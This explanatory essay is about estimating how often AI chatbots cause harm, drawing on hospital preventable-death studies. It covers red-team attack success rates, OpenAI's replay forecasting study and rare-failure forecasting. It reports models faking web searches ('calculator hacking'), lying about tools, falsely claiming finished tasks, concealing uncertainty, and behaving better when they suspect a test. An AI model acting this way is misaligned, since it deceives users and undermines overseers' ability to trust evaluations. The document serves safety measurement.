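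Flaatten and colleagues then reviewed all 1,185 deaths in three hospitals around Bergen in 2011. They classed 16 deaths, or 1.4%, as preventable or probably preventable. Including another 18 they couldn't decide about raises the share to 2.9%. The 34% includes adverse events that nobody could have prevented, so it is fairer to compare it with the 72 deaths, or 6%, that they classed as unnatural under Norwegian law, a category that includes errors and accidents in treatment. The gap is still more than fivefold within a single country, so differences between health systems can't be the main cause.

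Chance could explain part of the gap, since a sample of admissions contains few deaths. When five Danish hospitals first used the same sampling method, reviewers found no fatal adverse events. A looser standard for deciding what caused a death probably explains much of the rest. Shojania and Dixon-Woods give the example of a patient dying of sepsis who gets an avoidable rash from an antibiotic, which probably plays no part in his death. A reviewer who starts from the death is less likely to count the rash as a cause.

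Starting from deaths can also make the total too low. The Bergen team judged preventability only for sudden or unexpected deaths, and set aside 895 of the 1,185 deaths as expected. If doctors missed a cancer until it was untreatable, the patient's death would have looked expected. All these studies also leave out patients who died at home from an error made in hospital.

The reviewers were no more consistent than in earlier studies. When second reviewers re-read 486 of the English files, their agreement with the first reviewers had a kappa of 0.45. In Ottawa, Kobewka and colleagues had four doctors rate each of the 480 deaths, and the reliability of a single doctor was only 0.14. A statistical model of the ratings put 8.4% of the deaths in a "possibly preventable" class, but a single doctor would have recognised only a quarter of those.

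Kobewka and colleagues nevertheless think that only some of the 8.4% were truly preventable and that published rates are too high, because disagreement between reviewers inflates the rate of anything rare. They may be right, but their data are also consistent with doctors overlooking real cases. Their reviewers put the chance that a death could have been prevented above 50% in only 2.7% of individual ratings, which is close to Rodwin and colleagues' pooled rate. These studies may therefore agree on a rate of around 3% partly because doctors are rarely willing to call a death avoidable.

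### Messages, conversations and users

AI companies can count harm per message, per conversation or per user, and these rates can differ by a factor of a hundred. Suppose a chatbot fails in 0.01% of its messages and each user exchanges 100 messages with it a week. If the failures are independent, the share of users who meet at least one failure in a week is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{100} \approx 1\%$$

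If failures cluster, they affect far fewer users. A chatbot that has begun to go along with someone's delusion may continue for the rest of the conversation, and the same person may return to the subject the next day. Among a million users, 10,000 failures could affect 10,000 people once each or a much smaller number of people repeatedly.

| Failures per affected user | Users affected per week | Share of users |
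|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearly the independent case) | 10,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 (every message fails) | 100 | 0.01% |

The rate per message doesn't determine how many people are harmed. The auditor also needs the average number of failures per affected user, and can measure it only by recording which messages came from the same person. Concentrating failures in the same users also affects how bad the harm is, since one bad reply among 100 is probably much less dangerous than 100 bad replies in a row.

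OpenAI's estimates of distress among ChatGPT users allow a rough check because the company published them as shares of both messages and users. According to Gizmodo, ChatGPT handles about 18 billion messages a week, so the 0.01% with possible signs of psychosis or mania come to 1.8 million. If these were scattered at random among 800 million users, nearly 1.8 million people, or 0.22% of users, would have sent them. OpenAI estimated 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, so each of them sent about three such messages on average.

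The published percentages are so heavily rounded that the true average could be between 1.5 and 5. They also describe signs of distress in users, and the model's failures may cluster more or less than those signs do. Still, assuming that messages were independent when calculating the number of people from the message rate would have produced an overestimate of about threefold.

The period a rate covers matters as much as its unit. If the same 560,000 people show these signs every week, the yearly total is also 560,000. If they are different people each week, the total is about 29 million. A weekly rate can't show which figure is closer, so a company has to follow users for a year to count how many people show the signs in that time.

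The choice of unit also affects which users the sample represents. Suppose nine users in ten send 10 messages a week and the tenth sends 910. About 91% of the messages in a random sample would then come from the heavy users, so the sample's failure rate would mostly reflect their use. This sample suits an estimate of the number of bad messages. To estimate the number of people harmed, the auditor should draw a random sample of users and read everything each of them wrote.

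### What an attack success rate measures

Red-teaming produces an even less representative sample, because the testers choose inputs likely to make the system misbehave. If a company reported that 27% of its red-team attempts succeeded, multiplying that rate by a billion monthly conversations would give 270 million failures a month. That estimate would be absurd, because hardly any of those conversations resemble the tests.

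Attack success rates are hard to interpret even as measures of how well a system resists attack. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often can't use these rates to compare two systems or two methods of attack. They point out that the rate is usually the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed. A tester can try many times to achieve one goal and count it as a success if any attempt works.

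In one comparison that they re-examined, researchers reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. For their own method, they had generated 392 answers to each request and picked the most promising. For the rival, they had judged a single answer. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 98\%$$

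By the same arithmetic as for messages and users, a system that fails once in a hundred attempts can have an attack success rate of 1% or 98%, depending on how many attempts the tester allows.

The choice of test requests can distort the rate just as badly. One widely cited set of tests includes ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, and its creators reported attack success rates above 80% in this category on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the rules for only one of the ten. They considered seven borderline and two harmless, so some of the recorded successes may have been reasonable answers to reasonable questions.

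Finally, an AI judge usually decides whether an attempt succeeded, and Fiedler found that a judge's error rates can differ between the systems it assesses. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems that both truly fail half the time get measured rates of 60% and 46%, even though the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's answers.

Their paper is about comparing attack success rates. Using those rates to estimate harm requires the same conditions, and the tests must also represent what people really do with the system.

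### Reweighting

In principle, an auditor can correct for the wrong mix. Let $a_g$ be the share of tests that use inputs of kind $g$, $w_g$ the share of real conversations that contain such inputs, and $r_g$ the failure rate on them. Then

$$\text{attack success rate} = \sum_g a_g\, r_g \qquad\qquad \text{failure rate in real use} = \sum_g w_g\, r_g$$

The auditor converts the first into the second by multiplying each test result by $w_g/a_g$ before averaging. The New York team weighted its extra files from risky specialties in the same way, and Pinterest does this with risky content.

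Both could do so because their samples came from real cases with known chances of selection. Red-teamers usually write their own inputs, so they have no selection probabilities and must get $w_g$ from another source.

Suppose a red team runs 1,000 tests, of which 900 are deliberate attacks and 100 are ordinary requests. For the last column, suppose also that one real conversation in 10,000 contains an attack.

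| Kind of input | Tests | Failures | Failure rate | Share of real conversations | Failures in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attack | 900 | 270 | 30% | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| Ordinary request | 100 | 0 | 0% | 99.99% | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 270 | 27% | 100% | 30,000 |

Reweighting reduces the estimate from 270 million to 30,000, a factor of 9,000. But the new total is proportional to the assumed frequency of attacks. If one conversation in 1,000 contains an attack, the total rises to 300,000. The 900 attack tests don't measure how often users attempt attacks. The auditor can learn that only from a sample of real conversations.

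The zero in the table is an even bigger problem. By the rule of three, 100 ordinary requests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%, or 30 million failures in a billion conversations. That upper limit is a thousand times the estimated number from attacks, yet the red team cared least about ordinary requests. To estimate harm in real use, the team should have spent most of its effort on them.

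Reweighting doesn't work for inputs that the red team never tried. For these, $a_g$ is zero, so there are no results to reweight and the formula would divide by zero. If long conversations with lonely teenagers make up 1% of real use and the red team tested none, the overall failure rate could be up to one percentage point higher than the estimate. In a billion conversations, that would be up to 10 million more failures.

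The method also assumes that, within each kind, the tests resemble real inputs. Professional testers are probably more skilled than most people who try to misuse a chatbot, so a 30% failure rate against them may be too high for the public. That rate could also become too low, because attacks, unlike rare hospital complications, spread by copying. Once someone posts a working attack online, other people will use it, and both its frequency and its success rate will rise.

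Even a perfect reweighting gives only the rate of unwanted outputs, not the rate of harm those outputs cause, because some people will ignore the output or could easily have found the same information elsewhere.

### What red-teaming does establish

A successful attack proves that the failure is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism because it doesn't involve measuring a rate. If a company says its model never reveals users' private data, one confirmed case refutes the claim, even if the tester chose the input or needed 10,000 attempts. The tester only has to show that the output really was private data, which someone can check by hand.

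For some harms, knowing that a failure is possible is enough reason to act. A company that learns its model can give usable help with a biological weapon should fix the problem without waiting for an estimate of how many users have asked for it. Red-teaming is also an efficient way to find such failures, since a random sample of ordinary conversations would almost never contain one.

The reverse inference is much weaker. A red team that finds nothing shows only that its members failed with the methods and time they had. A low attack success rate also does not set an upper limit on failures in ordinary use, because a model can resist every deliberate attack and still give bad advice in response to an innocent question that no tester thought of.

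## Replaying real conversations to predict harm rates

Nobody could check the Institute of Medicine's total by counting, because no register of deaths from medical error existed. An AI developer, by contrast, can forecast how often a new model will misbehave and then measure how often it does after release.

In June 2026, OpenAI published a large test of this kind, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed real past conversations through a new model and used its replies to predict its behaviour after release, a method they call deployment simulation. Because the inputs are a random sample of what people typed, the method avoids the main problem with scaling up red-team success rates.

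### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps.

1. The team draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an older model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The team freezes the instructions for an AI judge, which grades every reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast.
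5. After release, the same judge grades the new model's real replies, and the team compares the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. For GPT-5.4, the team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden or unsafe content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing facts. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.4 by replaying conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2, mostly in December and January, and then checked them against about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 from two weeks in March. It made the forecasts for the earlier models only in retrospect.

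### More or less misbehaviour?

A company deciding whether to release a model wants to know first which problems will get worse. OpenAI already had a test for this, called Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations chosen because earlier models had misbehaved in them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) repeats the company's warning that error rates on such prompts don't represent normal use. The rates could still indicate the direction of change, if a model that fails more often on hard cases also fails more often in general.

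Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on forbidden content whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparisons, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

That gap depends heavily on extremist content, which accounts for three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts. No model had produced any on those prompts, so the test gave a tie, and the team counted ties as wrong. Replay got all three right, but its forecasts for extremism were only 0.7 to 1.9 per 100,000 replies. If each simulation contained about 200,000 replies, that is between one and three flagged replies, and each correct call depended on a difference of about one. Without extremism, Replay scores 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts scores 7 of 10. Across all 27 comparisons, including those where the real rate barely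 moved, the scores are 20 and 16. Replay is probably the better guide to direction, but 13 comparisons are too few to show by how much.

The case for replay is stronger when the aim is to predict a rate. To get rates from Challenging Prompts, the team fitted a line for each kind of content:

$$\log(\text{real rate}) = \alpha \log(\text{failure rate on Challenging Prompts}) + \beta$$

Each line was based on only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 never failed on the hard prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 replies. Replay predicted 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4. Replay was more accurate for six of the nine kinds of content that both methods covered.

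### The assumption that nothing changes

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a log scale. OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, equivalent to forecasting 15 cases per 100,000 when the real rate is 10.

Both figures are less impressive than they sound because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 concealed uncertainty roughly 50 times as often as it produced extremist content, so any forecast that puts the categories in their usual order will correlate well with the outcome. A fair test compares the forecast with the assumption that the new model will behave exactly like the old one. The published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 categories are enough to calculate how accurate that assumption would have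 been.

| GPT-5.4, 20 kinds of misbehaviour | Replay | Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the actual rates (log scale) | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Median error | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Forecasts wrong by more than 2 times | 5 | 7 |
| Largest error | 21 times | 5 times |

On these measures, replaying the conversations gained very little over copying last time's numbers.

The team's formal test came to a similar result. It had preregistered the test, meaning that it filed its hypotheses and scoring rule publicly before seeing the outcome. If the forecast rate is $p$ and the judge flags a share $\theta$ of real replies, the penalty is

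$$-\left[\theta \ln p + (1-\theta)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

The penalty is smallest when $p$ equals $\theta$. Replay had a lower penalty than assuming no change for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average penalty was slightly higher (p-value 0.66). The study therefore does not support the team's main hypothesis, that replay is more accurate.

The result also doesn't show that replay is useless, because this rule gives most weight to large errors on common behaviours. Three of the 20 behaviours account for about nine-tenths of the final difference.

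| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, replay forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. It did badly enough on inventing facts to roughly cancel out that success, so calculator hacking decided the overall result. With so few behaviours determining the average, the test was unlikely to produce a clear winner.

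Williams and colleagues emphasise the behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where replay came closer to the actual rate than the no-change assumption did in 8 of 11 cases. A company most needs to foresee these changes, but nobody knows before release which behaviours they will affect. Selecting those behaviours afterwards guarantees that the no-change assumption is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every case. Among the other nine behaviours, replay was closer in only three. The better argument for replay is that it can predict a change before release, which the no-change assumption can never do.

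Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts in March, before users had GPT-5.4. They then improved the replay software and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the results. After looking, they corrected two mistakes that had each made replay seem better than it was. The final comparison with Challenging Prompts has a p-value of 0.047, but they say it should not count as confirmatory. The March forecasts, the only ones filed before the release, did not convincingly beat either alternative, with p-values of 0.64 against no change and 0.13 against Challenging Prompts.

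The team deserves credit for publishing all of this. In its shorter summary, the company says only that it preregistered the GPT-5.4 predictions and does not mention that the main test failed.

### Why calculator hacking went wrong

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched. According to Williams and colleagues, an audit of replayed conversations would have caught this before release. That result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour and was found in retrospect.

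For GPT-5.4, replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Sampling error can't explain a miss of this size, because even if the forecast came from only three flagged replies in 200,000, the upper limit would be about 4.4 per 100,000. The forecast implied that the problem would shrink by 85%, but it tripled.

To find the cause, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This splits the error into two factors:

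$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual rate}} = \frac{\text{replay of GPT-5.2's conversations}}{\text{replay of GPT-5.4's conversations}} \times \frac{\text{replay of GPT-5.4's conversations}}{\text{actual rate}}$$

GPT-5.4 writes the replies in every term. The first fraction measures the effect of using old conversations instead of new ones. In the second fraction, the numerator and denominator use the same kind of conversations, so any difference comes from the replay environment, meaning the software and tools the model had during the simulation.

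The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, no behaviour's estimate would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. The team suspects that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live product, which it has since fixed. That is plausible, because calculator hacking depends on a browser tool.

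This helps the method, because engineers can repair software more easily than they can predict what people will ask. It also partly answers the objection that replaying only one reply misses problems that build up over a conversation. GPT-5.4's real conversations contain its own earlier replies, so the first fraction, which was never large, includes some of that effect. But these four models were closely related and used in the same product. Williams and colleagues caution that the result might not hold for a model with new abilities, which could attract different uses.

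The published rates show that five forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. They covered calculator hacking, inventing facts, extremism, encouraging emotional dependence, and claiming to have had experiences in the physical world. This could be a coincidence, but if it isn't, a company should be slower to trust a low forecast than a high one.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

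Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's conversations. To see whether they could still use the method, the team also tried it with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Volunteers had agreed to share these conversations in return for free access to two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Predictions based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for predictions based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat predictions were also right 64% of the time about which of two models would behave better, compared with 50% for guessing.

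Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, studied five models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. They describe the average error for the three newest models as roughly threefold. Some errors were larger, and 95% of their predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An auditor who predicted 10 cases per 100,000 would have to allow for anything from about 1 to 110, or between 9,000 and 1.1 million cases in a billion replies.

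The method did much worse on misbehaviour connected with agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. For six kinds of such misbehaviour, including calculator hacking and false claims to have finished a task, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few very large errors probably account for most of this figure, since nearly all the predictions fell within a factor of 11. WildChat contains little that resembles agents' work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

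Outside auditors also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the judge raised the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the judge needs to know what the model believed.

WildChat is still useful for finding problems. When GPT-5.1 answered these old conversations, calculator hacking appeared at about the rate seen in real use, although the models in the original chats didn't do it. An outside auditor could therefore use public data to discover an odd fault in a new model, or to sort common failures from rare ones. The estimates are too inaccurate to support a national or worldwide total, and the auditor would need a different collection to study agents.

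Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, a testing tool from the rival company Anthropic, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may be "marking its own homework". A second judge, also an OpenAI model, gave almost the same order. They had no real-use data from the other companies to check the ranking against.

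### The same judge on both sides

Even a perfect forecast would show only that the team can predict how often its AI judge will flag a reply. The same judge grades the replayed replies and the real ones, so its mistakes affect both sets of grades and can hide a bad forecast.

Suppose the true rate of some harm is 10 per 100,000 replies and replay produces only 2. The judge catches every real case but also flags 50 harmless replies in every 100,000. The forecast is then 52 and the measured outcome is 60, so the forecast appears too low by a factor of 1.15 when replay actually underestimates the harm by a factor of 5. Now suppose replay reproduces the true rate, and the judge raises no false alarms but misses half of the real cases in both the replayed and the real conversations. The forecast will match the measured outcome, but both will be half the true rate.

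The judge found 63.4 cases of harassment per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, and one false alarm in every 1,600 replies would be enough to produce all of them. OpenAI had validated its judges for earlier reports, but its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviour. People would need to grade a random sample of both replayed and real replies to learn how closely the two rates agree once the judge's errors are corrected.

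Flagged replies also vary in how much harm they cause, if any. If a chatbot pretends to search while doing a sum, the user may get the right answer and never notice. A reply that encourages a delusion could do serious damage, but the judge found only 5.2 such replies per 100,000 from GPT-5.4. The study tests whether a rate from one set of conversations applies to another, which is one of the steps critics disputed in the hospital estimate. It does not test how harm is judged or attributed.

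The rates also describe only part of ChatGPT's use. The team left out people who don't let OpenAI train on their data, unsaved temporary chats, business accounts, outside software that uses the models, and any conversation with an attached file. These exclusions respect users' privacy, but people who take care to keep a conversation private may be discussing more sensitive things. Both the forecast and the check omit the excluded conversations, so comparing the two can't show whether those conversations have a different rate of harm.

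Sample size also limits the method. OpenAI says it can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT handles 18 billion messages a week, so a failure just below that limit could still happen almost 90,000 times a week.

The limit for discovering a *new* kind of misbehaviour is higher. The team found no new kinds in GPT-5.4's real conversations and concluded that none occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. That conclusion assumes the automated audit never misses a kind that appears at least ten times in the sample. The only evidence that the audit is this reliable is its success with calculator hacking, which was much more common than that.

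### Later forecasts and outside checks

The fifth step, measuring again after release, separates this method from an ordinary extrapolation, and OpenAI has not always done it. The company published forecasts for GPT-5.5, the next model, but then changed its replay software so much that it could not fairly compare the forecasts with the outcome. It says it will prioritize making such checks possible in future.

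The repairs seem to have helped. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error from the environment was only a factor of 1.2. For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, the company forecast 8.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies. That is less than a seventh of the rate it had measured for GPT-5.4, but the replay software changed in between, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall is real.

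OpenAI has also extended the method to coding agents. Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent reads and changes files, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. A second AI model therefore imitates the tools' responses. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with the new model and with GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. If the cases are independent, the reduction is between about 30% and 70%, allowing for sampling error.

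A model may behave better than usual when it suspects a test. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed this awareness, it still found 57% fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol. This supports the comparison, though a model can also suspect a test without writing it down. The ordinary chat replays in the June study did not have this problem. An AI model asked to spot tests labeled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, along with 5.4% of the real ones and nearly all of the traditional tests.

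In the comments on a forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a reader asked what makes models suspicious during a replay. The answer was tools that return errors and files that change unexpectedly. Williams and colleagues mention that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so a replay whose tools work too smoothly could make a model look safer than it is.

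No independent replication or detailed outside critique seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The nearest outside work is *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations. The bank ran batches of 100 conversations in under ten minutes and caught faults such as failed tool calls before they reached customers. But Nubank uses simulation to choose between versions of an agent and relies on live results for the final decision, so its experience doesn't show whether simulated failure rates match real ones.

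A full replication would need access to a developer's private conversation data. OpenAI's preregistered forecasts are public, so anyone can check that the company didn't change them later. The outcomes come from OpenAI's own judge and data, so outsiders have to take them on trust. The company could let an independent auditor sample the real replies and have them graded by people who don't know the forecast.

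## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in the sample

If a chatbot fails once in a million replies, a developer who replays 200,000 conversations will probably not see the failure, though it could still happen thousands of times a week in real use. Hospital reviewers could not avoid this problem, because each patient has an operation only once. If the patient recovered, the file would look the same whether the risk of a fatal error had been 1% or 0.001%.

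AI auditors can run the same case thousands of times. A language model generates its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). When set to always output the most probable next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, and Qwen to 64%.

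Mistakes by the AI judge could account for some of that rise. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of the requests would seem to have produced a harmful answer even if none had. Still, a query that has never failed in testing has some probability of failing, and auditors can measure that probability.

### A straight line through the near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such probabilities to forecast failures at a larger scale. They define a query's elicitation probability, $p$, as the probability that the query produces the unwanted output. An auditor can estimate $p$ by sampling many answers to the query. If the unwanted output is one fixed sentence, the auditor can calculate $p$ directly from the model's word probabilities, even when $p$ is one in a trillion.

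The next step converts each probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

A higher score means a likelier failure. The score can take any value, so a forecast score always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, the method assumes that for the highest scores

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

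with a negative slope $a$. This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For many kinds of data, the logarithm of this share falls in a nearly straight line at the top of the range.

Jones and colleagues fit the line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test set. According to Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, they appear to place the $i$-th highest of $m$ scores at a share of $i/(m+1)$. The line then gives the score that one query in $n$ should exceed, which serves as the forecast for the worst of $n$ queries:

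$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a} \qquad\qquad p = e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$$

Suppose an auditor tests 999 queries and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line with $a = -3.32$ and $b = -15.63$.

| Query | Share of queries above this score | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth highest in the test | 1 in 100 | −3.32 | 1 in a trillion |
| Highest in the test | 1 in 1,000 | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
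| Forecast, worst of 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| Forecast, worst of 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | −1.24 | 3% |
| Forecast, worst of a million | 1 in a million | −0.55 | 18% |

In this example, each tenfold increase in the number of queries halves the number of zeros in the odds of failure, from twelve to six to three. If the auditor ran each test query once, they would almost certainly see no failures, and the rule of three would give only an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. The forecast also indicates that one query in 100,000 may fail 3% of the time.

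With only ten points, the line is sensitive to each of them. If the test query with the highest failure rate had failed once in 100,000 runs instead of once in a million, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 3% to 10%. If it had failed once in 10 million, the forecast would fall to about 1%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published their results in February 2025. They tested models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 series, which Anthropic has since replaced, so the results are evidence about the method rather than about current models. The main experiments covered 19 outputs containing dangerous chemical or biological information. For each output, an AI model wrote 100,000 queries. The team used a small set of queries to forecast the highest probability that any query in a large, separate set would produce the output, then compared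 the forecast with the highest probability it measured.

When the team used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test set sizes, forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

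The average error for the worst query was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must typically have been off by a factor of at least 2,500. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these errors averaged less than two percentage points, but they would matter more to a company that multiplies the result by a billion.

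Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model can convey the same information in many ways. The team also ran a smaller, more realistic test, sampling answers to 10,000 queries and searching them for a keyword. A developer would most want to know about the cases where no test query produced the keyword more than half the time but a query in the larger set did. The forecasts predicted 75% of these cases.

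Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most about 1,000. They expect the method to work for much larger deployments, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion conversations means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and they had no data to test the method at that scale.

### The same distribution, and even that may not be enough

All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from the same pool. A developer can't guarantee it, because users find new uses for a model and attackers adapt to its defences. A forecast based on last year's queries, or on a red team's, therefore applies only to a larger number of queries of the same kind.

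Schwarzer and Niekum found large forecasting errors even without a change in distribution. They took real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, they split 2,300 prompts at random and used 250 of them to forecast the worst of the other 2,050. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the second set was about eight times as large as the first. They chose this example to show a large error, but eight of the 40 sets of prompts had larger underestimates.

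They trace the errors to three causes. Chance variation in the top ten scores tends to make the forecast too high, which may explain why only 34% of the earlier forecasts were too low. The true tail may also curve, which can push the forecast in either direction. Finally, the test set may miss some rare, risky kind of query, in which case the forecast will be too low.

The hardest problem to fix is a kind of query that is missing from the test entirely. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to a dangerous kind. A test of 900 queries has only about a 9% chance of including one, while a deployment of 90,000 will contain about nine. If results on the common queries carry no information about the dangerous ones, no method of extrapolating from the test can help.

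Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its highest scores lie closer to the forecast line. On new sets of toxic prompts, a version of this training that changes the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets. They warn that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of risk, because the model may learn to fail in ways that the score doesn't detect. They trained only small models, with at most 8 billion parameters.

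### Sampling from a model that fails more often

These forecasts require an accurate probability for each test query, and estimating one by repeated sampling takes many runs when failures are rare. To measure a one-in-a-million failure rate to within 10%, an auditor needs to observe about 384 failures, which takes about 384 million runs.

Importance sampling can reduce that number. The auditor draws answers from a modified model that fails much more often, then weights each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it:

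$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the estimated probability of failure, $y_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ answers from the modified model, $p(y_i)$ and $q(y_i)$ are the probabilities that the original and modified models give to that answer, and $h(y_i)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 runs, and the modified model produces the same harmful answers in half of its runs. Each harmful answer is then 5,000 times as common as in the original model, so the auditor gives each one a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. In 500 runs of the modified model, the auditor finds about 250 harmful answers. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 0.01%, which matches the original model's failure rate, and its margin of error is about 9% of the estimate. In 500 runs of the original model, the auditor would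 find no failures 95% of the time.

The estimate is correct on average if the modified model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. But a single estimate may still be far off. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give its variance in a form equivalent to

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mu^2}{N}\cdot\frac{1 - r + \chi^2}{r}$$

where $\mu$ is the true probability and $r$ is the share of the modified model's answers that are harmful. The term $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the modification has boosted the different harmful answers. It is zero if all of them became more common by the same factor. It explodes when the modified model rarely produces a harmful answer that accounts for much of the original model's risk.

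For example, suppose the original model has two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of 0.005%. The modified model gives the first kind half the time but the second only once in 100,000 runs. In 500 runs, the auditor will almost certainly see only the first kind and report 0.005%, half the true rate. In about one audit in 200, an answer of the second kind will appear with a weight of 5 and raise the estimate to about 1%, which is 100 times too high. The estimates average out to the true rate of 0.01% over many audits, although none of them is close to it.

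The auditor can't detect this problem from a typical sample. Auditors often check the effective sample size, which falls when a few large weights dominate. In the example, all the harmful answers in a typical sample have the same weight, so this check doesn't reveal the problem. Yang and colleagues warn that unseen failures can make the true variance arbitrarily large while the measured effective sample size stays high.

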